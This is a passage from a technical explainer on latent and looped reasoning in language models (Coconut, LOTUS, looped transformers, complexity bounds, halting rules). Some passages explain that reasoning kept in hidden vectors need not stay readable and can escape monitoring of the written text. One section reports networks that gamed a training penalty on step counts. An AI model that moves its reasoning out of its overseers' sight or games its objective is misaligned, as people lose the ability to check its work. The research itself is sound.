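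The stages were essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on only the last stage, it solved 14.4% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than a model they trained to answer without reasoning. Training is also slow, because a solution with *n* continuous thoughts takes *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence. An ordinary model can process every position of a written solution at once, because the text supplies all the inputs in advance.

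### Carrying a vector instead of a token

A vector can hold far more information than a token, though a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity. Picking a token discards the model's uncertainty. If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, and then outputs "4", the bottom layer at the next position receives the same input as if 4 had had a probability of 100%.

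*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes a benefit of losing the alternatives: committing to one path makes precise computation possible, though it risks an early mistake. Picking a token works like rounding, since a vector that is slightly off still produces a clean "4". A continuous thought carries both the alternatives and the small errors into the next step.

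Training also shapes the two kinds of carried state differently. In ordinary training on written solutions, the loss compares each reasoning token with one that a person or another model wrote, so the model learns to produce steps that people can read. Backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a token, because a small change in the weights either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to a different token. Continuous thoughts involve no such choice, so the training signal can run from the answer back through every thought to the weights that produced it, and adjust them in whatever direction makes the answer more likely.

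The model can therefore use any encoding that the next pass can read. Suppose one model stores the 4 in a direction that its output layer would turn into the word "4", and another stores it in a scrambled direction that its own lower layers can decode. If both go on to write the same answer, they have the same loss, so training does not favor the readable encoding. Some steps may still be legible in Coconut, because it starts from a model that could write them out. Hao and colleagues ran the first thought through the output layer on a mathematics problem and found intermediate values from the calculation, although their loss does not reward keeping those values readable.

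### What Coconut achieved

The experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing methods. Besides GSM8K, Hao and colleagues tested the model on two sets of logic problems. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. In ProsQA, which they created, the model reads facts about invented categories ("every dax is a wug") and decides which of two categories something belongs to. The facts form a network with many dead ends.

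The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens, including thoughts, in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
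| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |

A pause token is a learned filler token that gives the model an extra position to compute in, but it doesn't carry the top layer's output back to the bottom layer. The token counts exclude pause tokens.

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but a model trained through the same stages without continuous thoughts came within 1.5 points of Coconut. Most of the gain therefore came from gradually removing the written steps during training. The continuous thoughts made a clear difference only on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens but almost 9 points lower than written reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reran Coconut on all three tests and got nearly the same scores.

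Adding more continuous thoughts improved accuracy only up to a point. Hao and colleagues saw GSM8K accuracy rise as they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one to two. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested Coconut with larger totals, from 6 thoughts to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while Coconut's speed advantage shrank from 3.1 to 1.4 times.

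### Can one thought hold several branches of a search?

Hao and colleagues proposed a more interesting explanation for the ProsQA result, which is that a single vector could hold several possible next steps at once. In the eight-box puzzle, each box has one slip, so there is never a choice to make. Suppose box 1 held two slips, 4 and 6, and only one of them led to the box you wanted. A model that writes its steps has to pick one number and may have to come back later for the other. A model that reasons in vectors could mix the vectors for 4 and 6, and the next pass could then look up both boxes and produce a mixture of 7 and 5. Researchers call such a mixture a superposition, and moving all the candidates forward together is called breadth-first search.

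Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and measured the probability of each category it might name. In one problem, "lempus" was the most likely category after the first thought, with a probability of only 0.33. After the second thought, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87. "Rorpus" lies on a branch from "grimpus", another early candidate, so the model had apparently not ruled out that branch after the first thought.

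*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer can work this way. The model is given a network of *n* points joined by one-way arrows, a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached by following the arrows. A transformer with only two layers can find the right destination in *D* continuous thoughts, where *D* is the network's diameter, the longest distance between any two connected points. In the construction, each thought is a superposition of several search paths, and each pass extends all of them by one arrow. The best known method for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers takes a number of steps proportional to *n*². For a network with 100 points and a diameter of 10, that is on the order of 10,000 written steps, compared with 10 continuous thoughts.

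The *n*² figure comes from the best known method, and Zhu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether fewer written steps would be enough. The proof also assumes that the vectors for different tokens are all at right angles to each other, so that the model can separate a sum of them without interference. This requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, which is easy for a small network of points but impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Real models have to use vectors that overlap slightly.

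Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts that beat a 12-layer model with written thoughts on this task. They report that superposition appeared even though the training examples showed only the best route. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), analyses training on the same problem to explain why.

Later experiments suggest that models which start from ordinary language training don't do this. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) repeated the interruption test on GPT-2 with better controls. Coconut showed the expected pattern, with probability gradually concentrating on the right branch. So did the model with pause tokens, which has no vector feedback and so can't pass a set of candidates from thought to thought. Keeping the feedback but mixing up the training stages reversed the pattern. The pattern Hao and colleagues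 observed therefore seems to come from the curriculum.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from trained models. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA. In another test, they ran the model on two problems with different answers and copied the thoughts from the first run into the second. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts restored more of the first run's output than copying vectors from the question did. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect. The thoughts therefore affect the model's answers in arithmetic, but have very little effect on ProsQA, the task that inspired the superposition claim.

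Removing the thoughts can raise accuracy. The model with mixed-up stages scored 39.1% on GSM8K without them and 30.8% with them, probably because its training had also included many written steps. A model may use its thoughts when it has them and another method when it doesn't, so Aswal and colleagues treat the thoughts' influence as a matter of degree.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found the same thing on ProsQA. It tested four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and none lost more than one point without its thoughts. The final answer was already the leading candidate in the thoughts at the start. The model had computed it in a single forward pass and then copied it from one thought to the next.

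Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did show signs of superposition. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Guessing between two candidates would give about 50%, so part of the drop probably came from putting the model in a situation that never arose in training. Making the vectors longer improved accuracy much more than adding layers. This fits the proof, which requires enough room in the vectors to keep the candidates apart. Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition, but a pretrained model with enough layers has an easier way to solve these problems.

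### Mixing tokens

Soft Thinking, a 2025 method that needs no extra training, makes each reasoning input a superposition of tokens. The model calculates its usual probabilities for the next token, and the software feeds in the average of all the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for 4 plus 0.4 times the vector for 6. This input carries more information than a single token, but someone with access to the software can still list the tokens in the mix at every step.

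Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They replaced a single mixed input with its most likely token and compared the resulting vectors inside the network. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so the model treated the mixture almost exactly like the single token.

One token usually dominated the mixture. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of 96% of one token and 4% of another. When the model spread the weight more evenly, it was often between prepositions or punctuation marks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that next-token training leads a model to settle on one word by its last layers. The experiment shows that Soft Thinking adds little to such a model, but it provides less evidence about what the model would do with a mixture of two equally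 promising steps.

### Supervising the thoughts

Coconut learns its thoughts only from their effect on the text that follows, and later methods add more direct guidance. CODI (Shen et al., 2025) uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own written reasoning. Training pushes the hidden vector at one chosen position in the latent version of the reasoning towards the matching vector in the written version. SIM-CoT (Wei et al., 2025) supervises every step by training an extra decoder to turn each thought back into the written step it stands for, so a thought that has lost the content of its step raises the loss.

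Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared these methods with written reasoning as models grow. They also introduced LOTUS, which combines continuous thoughts with a loop across depth. All the scores are for GSM8K:

| Base model | Written | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
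| Llama 3.2, 1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

With GPT-2, all the methods perform about equally well. At 3 billion parameters, CODI is almost 11 points behind written reasoning, and SIM-CoT narrows the gap by only 1.5 points. Fan, Svete and Lee say that no earlier latent method had matched written reasoning on mathematics above 1 billion parameters.

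They blame weak guidance for the accuracy gap, and they also object to producing thoughts one after another, which keeps much of the delay of writing. LOTUS places *K* blocks of blank latent positions after the question and processes them all together, *R* times:

*h*(*t*) = *F*(*E* + *h*(*t*−1), question)

*F* is the entire language model, *h*(*t*) holds the vectors at all the latent positions after pass *t*, and *E* holds the learned starting vectors, which the model adds back on every pass. The main experiments use six passes and six blocks of 25 positions. Each block corresponds to one written step, and six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K solutions.

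After the last pass, the model's ordinary output layer decodes every latent position, and a training loss compares each result with a token of the written solution. In the puzzle, the first block would have to produce "4", the second "7", and so on. A second loss applies to the final answer. The trained model produces its answer directly from the vectors without turning the blocks into words, although the first loss leaves much of the written solution recoverable from them.

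The passes are necessary because later steps depend on earlier ones. Models trained with two passes scored 14.6%, rising to 23.2% with three, 52.6% with four, 68.1% with five and 70.0% with six. The two-pass model did far worse than one trained to answer without any reasoning, which scored 38.3%. Running the six-pass model for a seventh pass lowered its score slightly, to 69.3%. A six-pass model trained without the loss on the written steps scored 63.3%, slightly above SIM-CoT, so the loop accounts for a good part of the result and the supervision adds almost seven points.

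LOTUS also reduced the time spent reasoning from 339 to 133 milliseconds per problem. With solutions in full sentences, it scored 68.1% against 68.4% for written reasoning and took 141 milliseconds instead of 964. These times are for one problem at a time on an H100 processor, which can handle 150 positions almost as quickly as one. LOTUS does more arithmetic in total, because it processes 150 positions six times, or 900 in all, while a compact written solution has around 25 tokens. On a server with no spare capacity, the speed advantage would probably be smaller.

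Fan, Svete and Lee closed most of the gap on school mathematics after training a model on 385,000 such problems. They did not test other subjects, and their method fixes the number of blocks and passes in advance. It also needs a written solution for every training problem, so it shows that a model can compress reasoning people can already write down. It is weaker evidence that a model could discover long hidden procedures by itself.

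### Keeping the words and adding the vector

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe a model that writes ordinary text and passes vectors between positions as well. At each new position, the input combines the token *e* just written with the final vector *h* from the position before:

input = (*W*ₕ *h*) × σ(*W*ₑ *e*)

*W*ₕ and *W*ₑ are learned matrices, the multiplication is entry by entry, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The vector supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. Coconut's feedback stops when the latent mode ends, but here it continues for as long as the model generates text. This feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

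Wang and colleagues avoid the Feedback Transformer's slow, position-by-position training by running the model over the whole text more than once, and each pass can process all positions in parallel. The first pass is ordinary. Before the second, they shift all the final vectors from the first one position to the right and combine them with the tokens. A third pass does the same with the results of the second. In a typical run, 75% of the training batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Including the three-pass batches kept the loss flat for 30 feedback steps, whereas without them the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

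The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best of them scored 68.1% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. Reading the question twice, with feedback on the second reading, raised the score to 73.1%. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% when trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% when trained on a trillion tokens. Switching the feedback on and off gives the cleanest comparison because the weights stay the same. The comparison with ordinary models is less clean because the extra passes increased pretraining compute by half, and no ordinary model was trained with the same amount of compute.

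With the feedback on, the model also often wrote shorter solutions when it had not yet been instruction-trained and had no worked examples in the prompt. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from models that had to write everything out. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own solutions might preserve the shorter style, but they have not tried it. The shorter solutions are the main concern for someone monitoring the text, since the missing steps may have moved into the vectors.

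The feedback lets a chain of computation run across positions from start to finish without depending on the content of the words. The longest such chain is no longer than in an ordinary transformer, which can already pass results from position to position through its tokens.

A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the trained model makes little use of long hidden chains. They took four solutions the model had written with feedback, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct its internal state from the text. Exact reconstruction requires replaying every position in order. But three parallel passes, which allow only two trips from the top layer back to the bottom, gave keys and values within about 1.2% of the originals and the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. With the text fixed, information the vectors had carried over more than two trips therefore made almost no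 difference. Training had never used more than three passes, so it did not directly encourage the model to learn longer hidden chains.

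## Is the iteration unbounded in principle?

"Unbounded" can describe three kinds of loop, which differ in their exit rules. With *F* as the shared block, they look like this in code:

```
# fixed count
for t in range(T):
    h = F(h, x)

# capped
t = 0
while not done(h) and t < T:
    h = F(h, x)
    t = t + 1

# uncapped
while not done(h):
    h = F(h, x)
```

With a fixed count, the operator picks a `T` of any size before the run, and nothing the model computes can change it. A capped loop stops when a condition holds or after `T` passes, whichever comes first. An uncapped loop stops only when the condition holds, so it may run forever. Only the uncapped loop is unbounded in the sense of computability theory, where a program may need more steps than anyone can state in advance.

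| Architecture | Usual exit rule | Could it run uncapped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | None, since it has no loop | No |
| Universal Transformer | Fixed count, or a stopping test at each position | Yes, with the stopping test |
| Huginn | Count chosen by the user | Yes, if the user adds a stopping test |
| Ouro | Learned gate, trained for four passes | Yes, but far outside its training |
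| LOTUS | Six passes | Yes, with a stopping test, but its latent positions stay fixed in number |
| Coconut | Fixed number of thoughts, or a learned classifier | Until the thoughts fill the context window |
| Written chain of thought | End marker or length limit | Until the text fills the context window |

The context window is the longest sequence a model can take in. The last column covers only what the architecture allows, not whether a trained model still gives sensible answers after a thousand passes.

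If the number of passes has the same cap for every input, a loop is equivalent to a deeper ordinary network. Huginn with 32 passes unrolls into 132 layers, so any limit that holds for all fixed-depth transformers also holds for Huginn at that setting.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists measure such limits with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates that operate on bits. (They are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a model.) A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems, such as adding a long list of numbers, that circuits of threshold gates can solve at constant depth, meaning that the longest path from input to output doesn't grow with the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

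William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume its numerical precision is proportional to log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input. Their proof replaces each layer with a piece of Boolean circuit, so a model with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*, where *a* is the constant depth needed to add *n* numbers. A longer input therefore adds gates but not depth. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0.

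The precision assumption is fairly generous, since log *n* bits are enough to point to any position in the input and real models use numbers of fixed size. A bigger weakness is that nobody has proved that the interesting problems lie outside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking a sequence of permutations of five items is outside it, but this is the conjecture mentioned earlier. Even if a problem is outside TC0, the theorem implies only that every fixed-depth transformer must fail on it at some input length, which could be ten symbols or ten million.

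### Letting the loop count grow with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied looped transformers whose loop count grows as log₂ *n*. Doubling the input length adds one pass, so a thousand tokens get about 10 passes and a million get about 20. They proved that this slow growth is enough to solve two kinds of problem that probably lie outside TC0.

One is recognising regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise in a single reading from left to right. The harder version of the box puzzle, with a new permutation at every step, is one such task, because the machine only has to store the current box. The looped model merges the first permutation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then merges the results in pairs until one remains. Eight permutations take three rounds. For a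 string of length *n*, the construction repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times and finishes with nine more layers. The same weights work for every length, whereas an earlier proof needed different weights for each.

The other problem is graph connectivity: given *n* points joined by arrows, decide whether a route leads from one point to another. The model repeatedly updates two sets of yes-or-no facts:

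- *C*(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true if the model already knows of a route from *i* to *k* and one from *k* to *j*.
- *B*(*i*, *j*) becomes true if *C*(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true for some *k*.

*B* starts with the single arrows. Each pass doubles the maximum number of arrows in the routes it covers, so ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ passes cover every possible route. The repeated block has two layers, with 17 layers before it and one after.

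The number of positions is a far more serious problem. The model needs *n*² tokens for the table of arrows and *n*³ blank tokens to hold the values of *C*. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary 32-layer transformer could handle 128 points this way and an 80-layer one could handle 2.1 billion. But 128 points require about 2.1 million blank tokens, and 2.1 billion points would require about 10²⁸. The construction also uses attention heads that attend to later positions, which standard language models don't have.

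For regular languages, the corresponding formula for an ordinary transformer is 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are guaranteed to handle inputs of up to 64 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107, which leaves out the rounding in their formula.

### How written steps compare

A few written steps add much less power than a few loops. A transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens stays inside TC0, because the possible texts of that length are few enough for a Boolean circuit to check them all in parallel. A fixed-depth model also stays inside TC0 when it is made wider, as long as the width grows only as a power of *n*.

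*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves a different result for long chains of thought. Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when the number of written steps is polynomial, meaning that it grows as some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

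| Computation allowed for an input of length *n* | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers or loops | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* written steps | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* loops | Regular languages and graph connectivity, but nothing beyond TC1 |
| About *n* written steps | Nothing that takes much more than *n*² time or more than about *n* memory |
| Any polynomial number of written steps | Exactly the problems in P |

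TC1 is like TC0 except that depth may grow as log *n*. Most complexity theorists think TC1 is much smaller than P. If so, a model needs more than log *n* loops to solve the hardest problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary Boolean circuit.

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) explain the difference between written and latent reasoning by representing a computation as a graph, with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow wherever one result depends on another. A written chain of thought works out one node per step, so it needs about as many steps as the graph has nodes. A looped or continuous-thought model can work out all the nodes at the same level together, so it needs only as many passes as the longest path has nodes. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can choose tokens at random, which lets it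 estimate quantities by sampling. Xu and Sato prove that it can therefore do some approximate counting that a deterministic latent model can't.

Xu and Sato's result on parallel passes assumes a separate model for each input length, with vectors whose size grows as a power of that length. Real models don't change size with their input. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions cover fewer problems, but they are closer to practice because their weights stay fixed.

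### How many passes the box puzzle needs

Repeated doubling lets an ordinary transformer follow many slips with few layers. It also suits a loop, because every round has the same steps and a single block can do them all. The loop carries the current box, a table of jumps and the number *k* in binary from one pass to the next. On each pass, the block reads the next binary digit of *k*, starting from the right. If the digit is 1, the block replaces the current box with the one the table lists for it. Either way, it then combines the table with itself, which doubles the length of every jump.

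For *k* = 5, which is 101 in binary, the passes go like this:

| Pass | Length of jump in the table | Digit of *k* | Current box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 slip | 1 | 1 → 4 |
| 2 | 2 slips | 0 | stays at 4 |
| 3 | 4 slips | 1 | 4 → 3 |

The answer is still 3, but it takes three passes instead of five. The number of passes equals the number of binary digits in *k*, so it grows only as log₂ *k*, and a million slips take 20 passes.

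Doubling saves depth but needs more memory. One lookup per pass needs only the current box and a counter, while doubling also needs the whole table, with every entry updated on every pass. This is why the trick suits loops better than text. With eight boxes and *k* = 1,000, a model writing its reasoning would have to write nine doubled tables, or 72 entries, which is still fewer than a thousand lookups. With a thousand boxes, the nine tables would have 9,000 entries, and following the slips one at a time would be quicker.

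*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for a similar task called *p*-hop. The input is a string of letters. Starting from the last letter, the model finds the previous place where the same letter occurs, moves to the letter right after it, and repeats this *p* times. One layer looped ⌊log₂ *p*⌋ + 2 times is enough. The vectors don't have to grow with the string, because the table of jumps is spread across the sequence and each position stores only its own jump. Every jump also goes backwards, which helps because a language model's attention sees only earlier positions. In the box puzzle some slips point forwards, so the model would first have to gather the table in one place.

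The memory requirement is easier to see in another of their constructions, which composes *n* elements of a group (such as permutations) by looping one layer ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times. The layer's feed-forward part has one neuron for every pair of group elements. Five items have 120 permutations, so the layer needs 14,400 neurons. With eight items there are 40,320 permutations, and it needs about 1.6 billion.

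### Replacing written steps with loops

Saunshi and colleagues also prove that loops can reproduce a chain of thought step by step. For any ordinary transformer that writes *m* tokens of reasoning, a looped transformer with a few more layers can give the same output after *m* loops if it receives the same input followed by *m* dummy tokens.

Suppose the original model would write 4, 7, 2, 8, 3. On its first pass, the looped model computes the 4 and stores it at the first dummy position. On the second pass, it computes the 7 and stores it at the next one. A counter in each vector keeps finished positions from changing. At the end of each pass, the feed-forward layers find the highest-scoring token and convert it back into an input vector, as the software outside an ordinary model would. Because this happens inside the looped model, it produces the same tokens without displaying them.

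The proof makes several assumptions:

- The original model always picks its most likely token, with no ties and no random sampling.
- Someone has to know *m* beforehand, to supply the dummy tokens and make the counter large enough. The counter adds about log(*n* + *m*) entries to each vector.
- Finding the highest-scoring token takes a number of neurons proportional to the square of the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 10 billion neurons.

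The theorem shows that, with enough loops and dummy positions, a looped transformer can represent a solution to every problem in P, just as written reasoning can. But the loop has a fixed length, and each pass processes every position to get one useful token, while an ordinary model with a KV cache processes only the new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two may still take a similar amount of time, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

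A model can also hide part of the reasoning and write the rest. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a looped model that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for every *L* steps, where *L* is the loop count. On the box puzzle, such a model with *L* = 10 would write down only every tenth box. The number of tokens and the context window are both smaller by a factor of *L* than in the same construction without loops.

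The KV cache holds the memory that is no longer in the text, with separate keys and values for each of the *L* passes. Zhou and Lu assume that the cache already contains the input in the required arrangement. They don't prove that reading a prompt normally would produce this arrangement, and their bounds leave out the resources needed to produce it. They call their suggestions about real language models conjectures.

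### A looped transformer wired as a computer

None of these constructions has a loop that selects its own next operation. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a transformer with such a loop, setting every weight by hand. It runs programs supplied in its input, much as a processor runs programs from memory.

The input positions fall into three areas. The commands hold the program, the memory holds its data, and the scratchpad is where computation happens. Every position has a binary address. The scratchpad also contains the program counter, the address of the next command.

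There is only one type of command, called SUBLEQ. SUBLEQ(*a*, *b*, *c*) subtracts the number at address *a* from the number at address *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to command *c*. Otherwise it goes on to the next command. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a single command of this kind is enough to write any program.

One pass through the transformer's nine layers runs one command:

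1. Attention compares the program counter with the address of every position and copies the matching command into the scratchpad.
2. Two attention heads use the addresses *a* and *b* to fetch the two numbers.
3. Feed-forward layers subtract one number from the other.
4. Attention writes the result back to address *b*.
5. Feed-forward layers check whether the result is zero or less and set the program counter to either *c* or the next command.
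6. A last layer rounds away the small errors that attention introduces.

The counting part of the box puzzle would take two commands and an end marker. The cells `left`, `one` and `zero` start at 5, 1 and 0.

```
1: SUBLEQ(one, left, 3)     subtract 1; at zero, go to 3
2: SUBLEQ(zero, zero, 1)    0 - 0 = 0, so always go to 1
3: END
```

The program runs command 1 five times and command 2 four times, so it reaches the end after nine passes. Command 2 is a back edge, and the test in command 1 is an exit rule. Neither appears in a diagram of the network, which would show only nine layers and one arrow from the top layer back to the bottom. An analyst would have to find the program's own control flow in the numbers the loop carries from one pass to the next.

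Even here, the outer loop runs a fixed number of times. Giannou and colleagues write it as `for i = 1 : T`, and reaching the end of the program doesn't stop it. Their end command subtracts 0 from a cell containing −1 and, because the result is below zero, jumps to itself, so every later pass leaves the state unchanged. If `T` is too small, the loop ends before the program finishes. An engineer could remove the cap by replacing `T` with a test for whether the state has stopped changing.

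A more flexible version of the machine replaces subtraction with a choice of built-in functions. With 13 layers, it can invert matrices or train a small model by gradient descent. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that 23 feed-forward layers in a loop can also work as a programmable computer, without attention.

### What the loop has to remember

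A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. Giannou and colleagues claim this for their machine only if it has infinite memory, but a network with a particular set of weights has finite memory. The vector width limits the length of the addresses, and the input has a fixed number of positions. A program that needs more memory needs a longer input and eventually a wider network.

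If a loop keeps overwriting the same vectors and its state takes up *b* bits, the state has at most 2^*b* possible values. A deterministic loop that runs for more passes than that must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. To be Turing-complete, a looped transformer therefore needs memory that can grow as well as an uncapped number of passes.

Written reasoning has memory that grows, because each step adds a token and leaves the earlier ones in place. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Early proofs needed numbers whose precision grew with the input, but Zhou and Lu credit Li and Wang with showing in 2025 that a model of fixed size and precision is enough. Coconut's memory also grows, since each thought takes up a new position. A looped language model that writes text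 has the text as growing memory, in addition to its loop.

In practice, the fixed state is very large. At about 65,000 bits per vector, a 100-token prompt gives the loop a raw capacity of about 6.5 million bits, equivalent to about 385,000 written tokens at 17 bits each.

Overwriting also has an advantage, because it lets a loop reuse its memory and run for exponentially many passes in polynomial space. A chain of thought that keeps all its text uses more space with every step, so polynomial space limits it to polynomially many steps and, as Zhou and Lu point out, to problems in P. In theory, a loop could go beyond P to problems that need little memory but an enormous amount of time, although solving them this way would take too long to be practical.

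### Whether training finds these solutions

All these proofs show that suitable weights exist. Giannou and colleagues warn that their method of choosing weights is unrelated to how developers train language models. Zhou and Lu suspect that models with large loop counts may be hard to train, because ordinary training compares a model's output with text and gives no direct guidance on the steps between tokens.

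Experimental results for shallow loops are more encouraging. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models on *p*-hop with strings of 256 letters. With *p* = 32, a single layer scored 49.0% when run once and 99.5% when looped six times, about the same as six separate layers (99.6%). Their construction would have used seven loops, so training produced a solution at least as efficient for strings of this kind. They also trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A single layer scored 0.0% when run once and 99.6% when looped 12 times.

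Merrill and Sabharwal tested how the depth needed grows with sequence length, using ordinary transformers without loops to track permutations of five items over up to 1,024 steps. They measured how far into the sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate and fitted a line to the best results. The depth needed was 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 layers, so each doubling of the length took about five more layers. The theory predicts four for ordinary transformers and eight for looped ones. Widening the models helped far less: in a similar fit for six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven steps to the length they could track.

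Looping yields smaller gains on ordinary language tasks. Saunshi and colleagues pretrained versions of a four-layer model with 1 to 12 loops and tested them on question answering, math problems and simple reasoning exercises. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from six loops to twelve helped about as much as going from three to six. They trained a separate model for each loop count, so these results don't show what happens when one model runs for more loops than it did in training.

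## How many iterations do trained models use, and what stops them?

The looped language models released so far make few passes, and a person usually sets the number. Nanbeige4.2-3B makes two, Ouro four and Huginn typically 32. A fixed count is the simplest exit rule, but it gives an easy token as many passes as a hard one. Other exit rules depend on something the model has computed, such as the output of a learned gate or the change since the last pass.

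### Adding up halting probabilities

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave networks a way to learn how many steps to take on each input. After step *n*, a small halting unit reads the state *s*(*n*) and produces a number between 0 and 1:

- *h*(*n*) = σ(*W* *s*(*n*) + *b*)
- stop at the first step *N* where *h*(1) + … + *h*(*N*) reaches 0.99
- output = *h*(1) *y*(1) + … + *h*(*N*−1) *y*(*N*−1) + *R* *y*(*N*)

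Here *y*(*n*) is the output the network would give after step *n*, and the remainder *R* makes the weights add up to 1. The network averages its states the same way before moving to the next input. Averaging makes the rule trainable because a small change in a halting value changes the result only slightly, whereas a hard choice between stopping and continuing would make the result jump.

Without a penalty on steps, a network trained this way takes as many as it can. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training loss, τ × (*N* + *R*), so that an extra step lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error enough. The developer has to choose τ by hand, and the results are sensitive to it. No general method could find the true minimum number of steps, since that would amount to solving the halting problem.

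Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to run many steps while keeping the penalty low. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and stopped much later. This put most of the probability on the first step, so the expected number of steps was low. But the networks made the vectors from the last step so large that they still dominated the average.

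In one experiment, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to say whether the count of ones was odd. Without adaptive computation time, it got almost 40% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. Graves capped the loop at 100 steps, but the trained networks stopped far earlier.

The Universal Transformer applies this rule separately at each position. A position that has stopped keeps its vector unchanged while the others continue, up to a maximum number of passes.

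### Ouro's learned gate

Ouro's gate also reads the state after each pass, but its output λ(*t*) is the probability of stopping at pass *t* if the model has not stopped already. The probability of exiting at pass *t* is therefore

*p*(*t*) = λ(*t*) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(*t*−1))

and the last pass gets whatever probability remains. The model stops at the first pass where the running total reaches a threshold *q*, which the operator chooses.

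The gate values in this example are invented:

| Pass | Gate value λ | Probability of getting this far | Probability of exiting here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.360 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.540 | 0.378 | 0.838 |
| 4 | not used | 0.162 | 0.162 | 1.000 |

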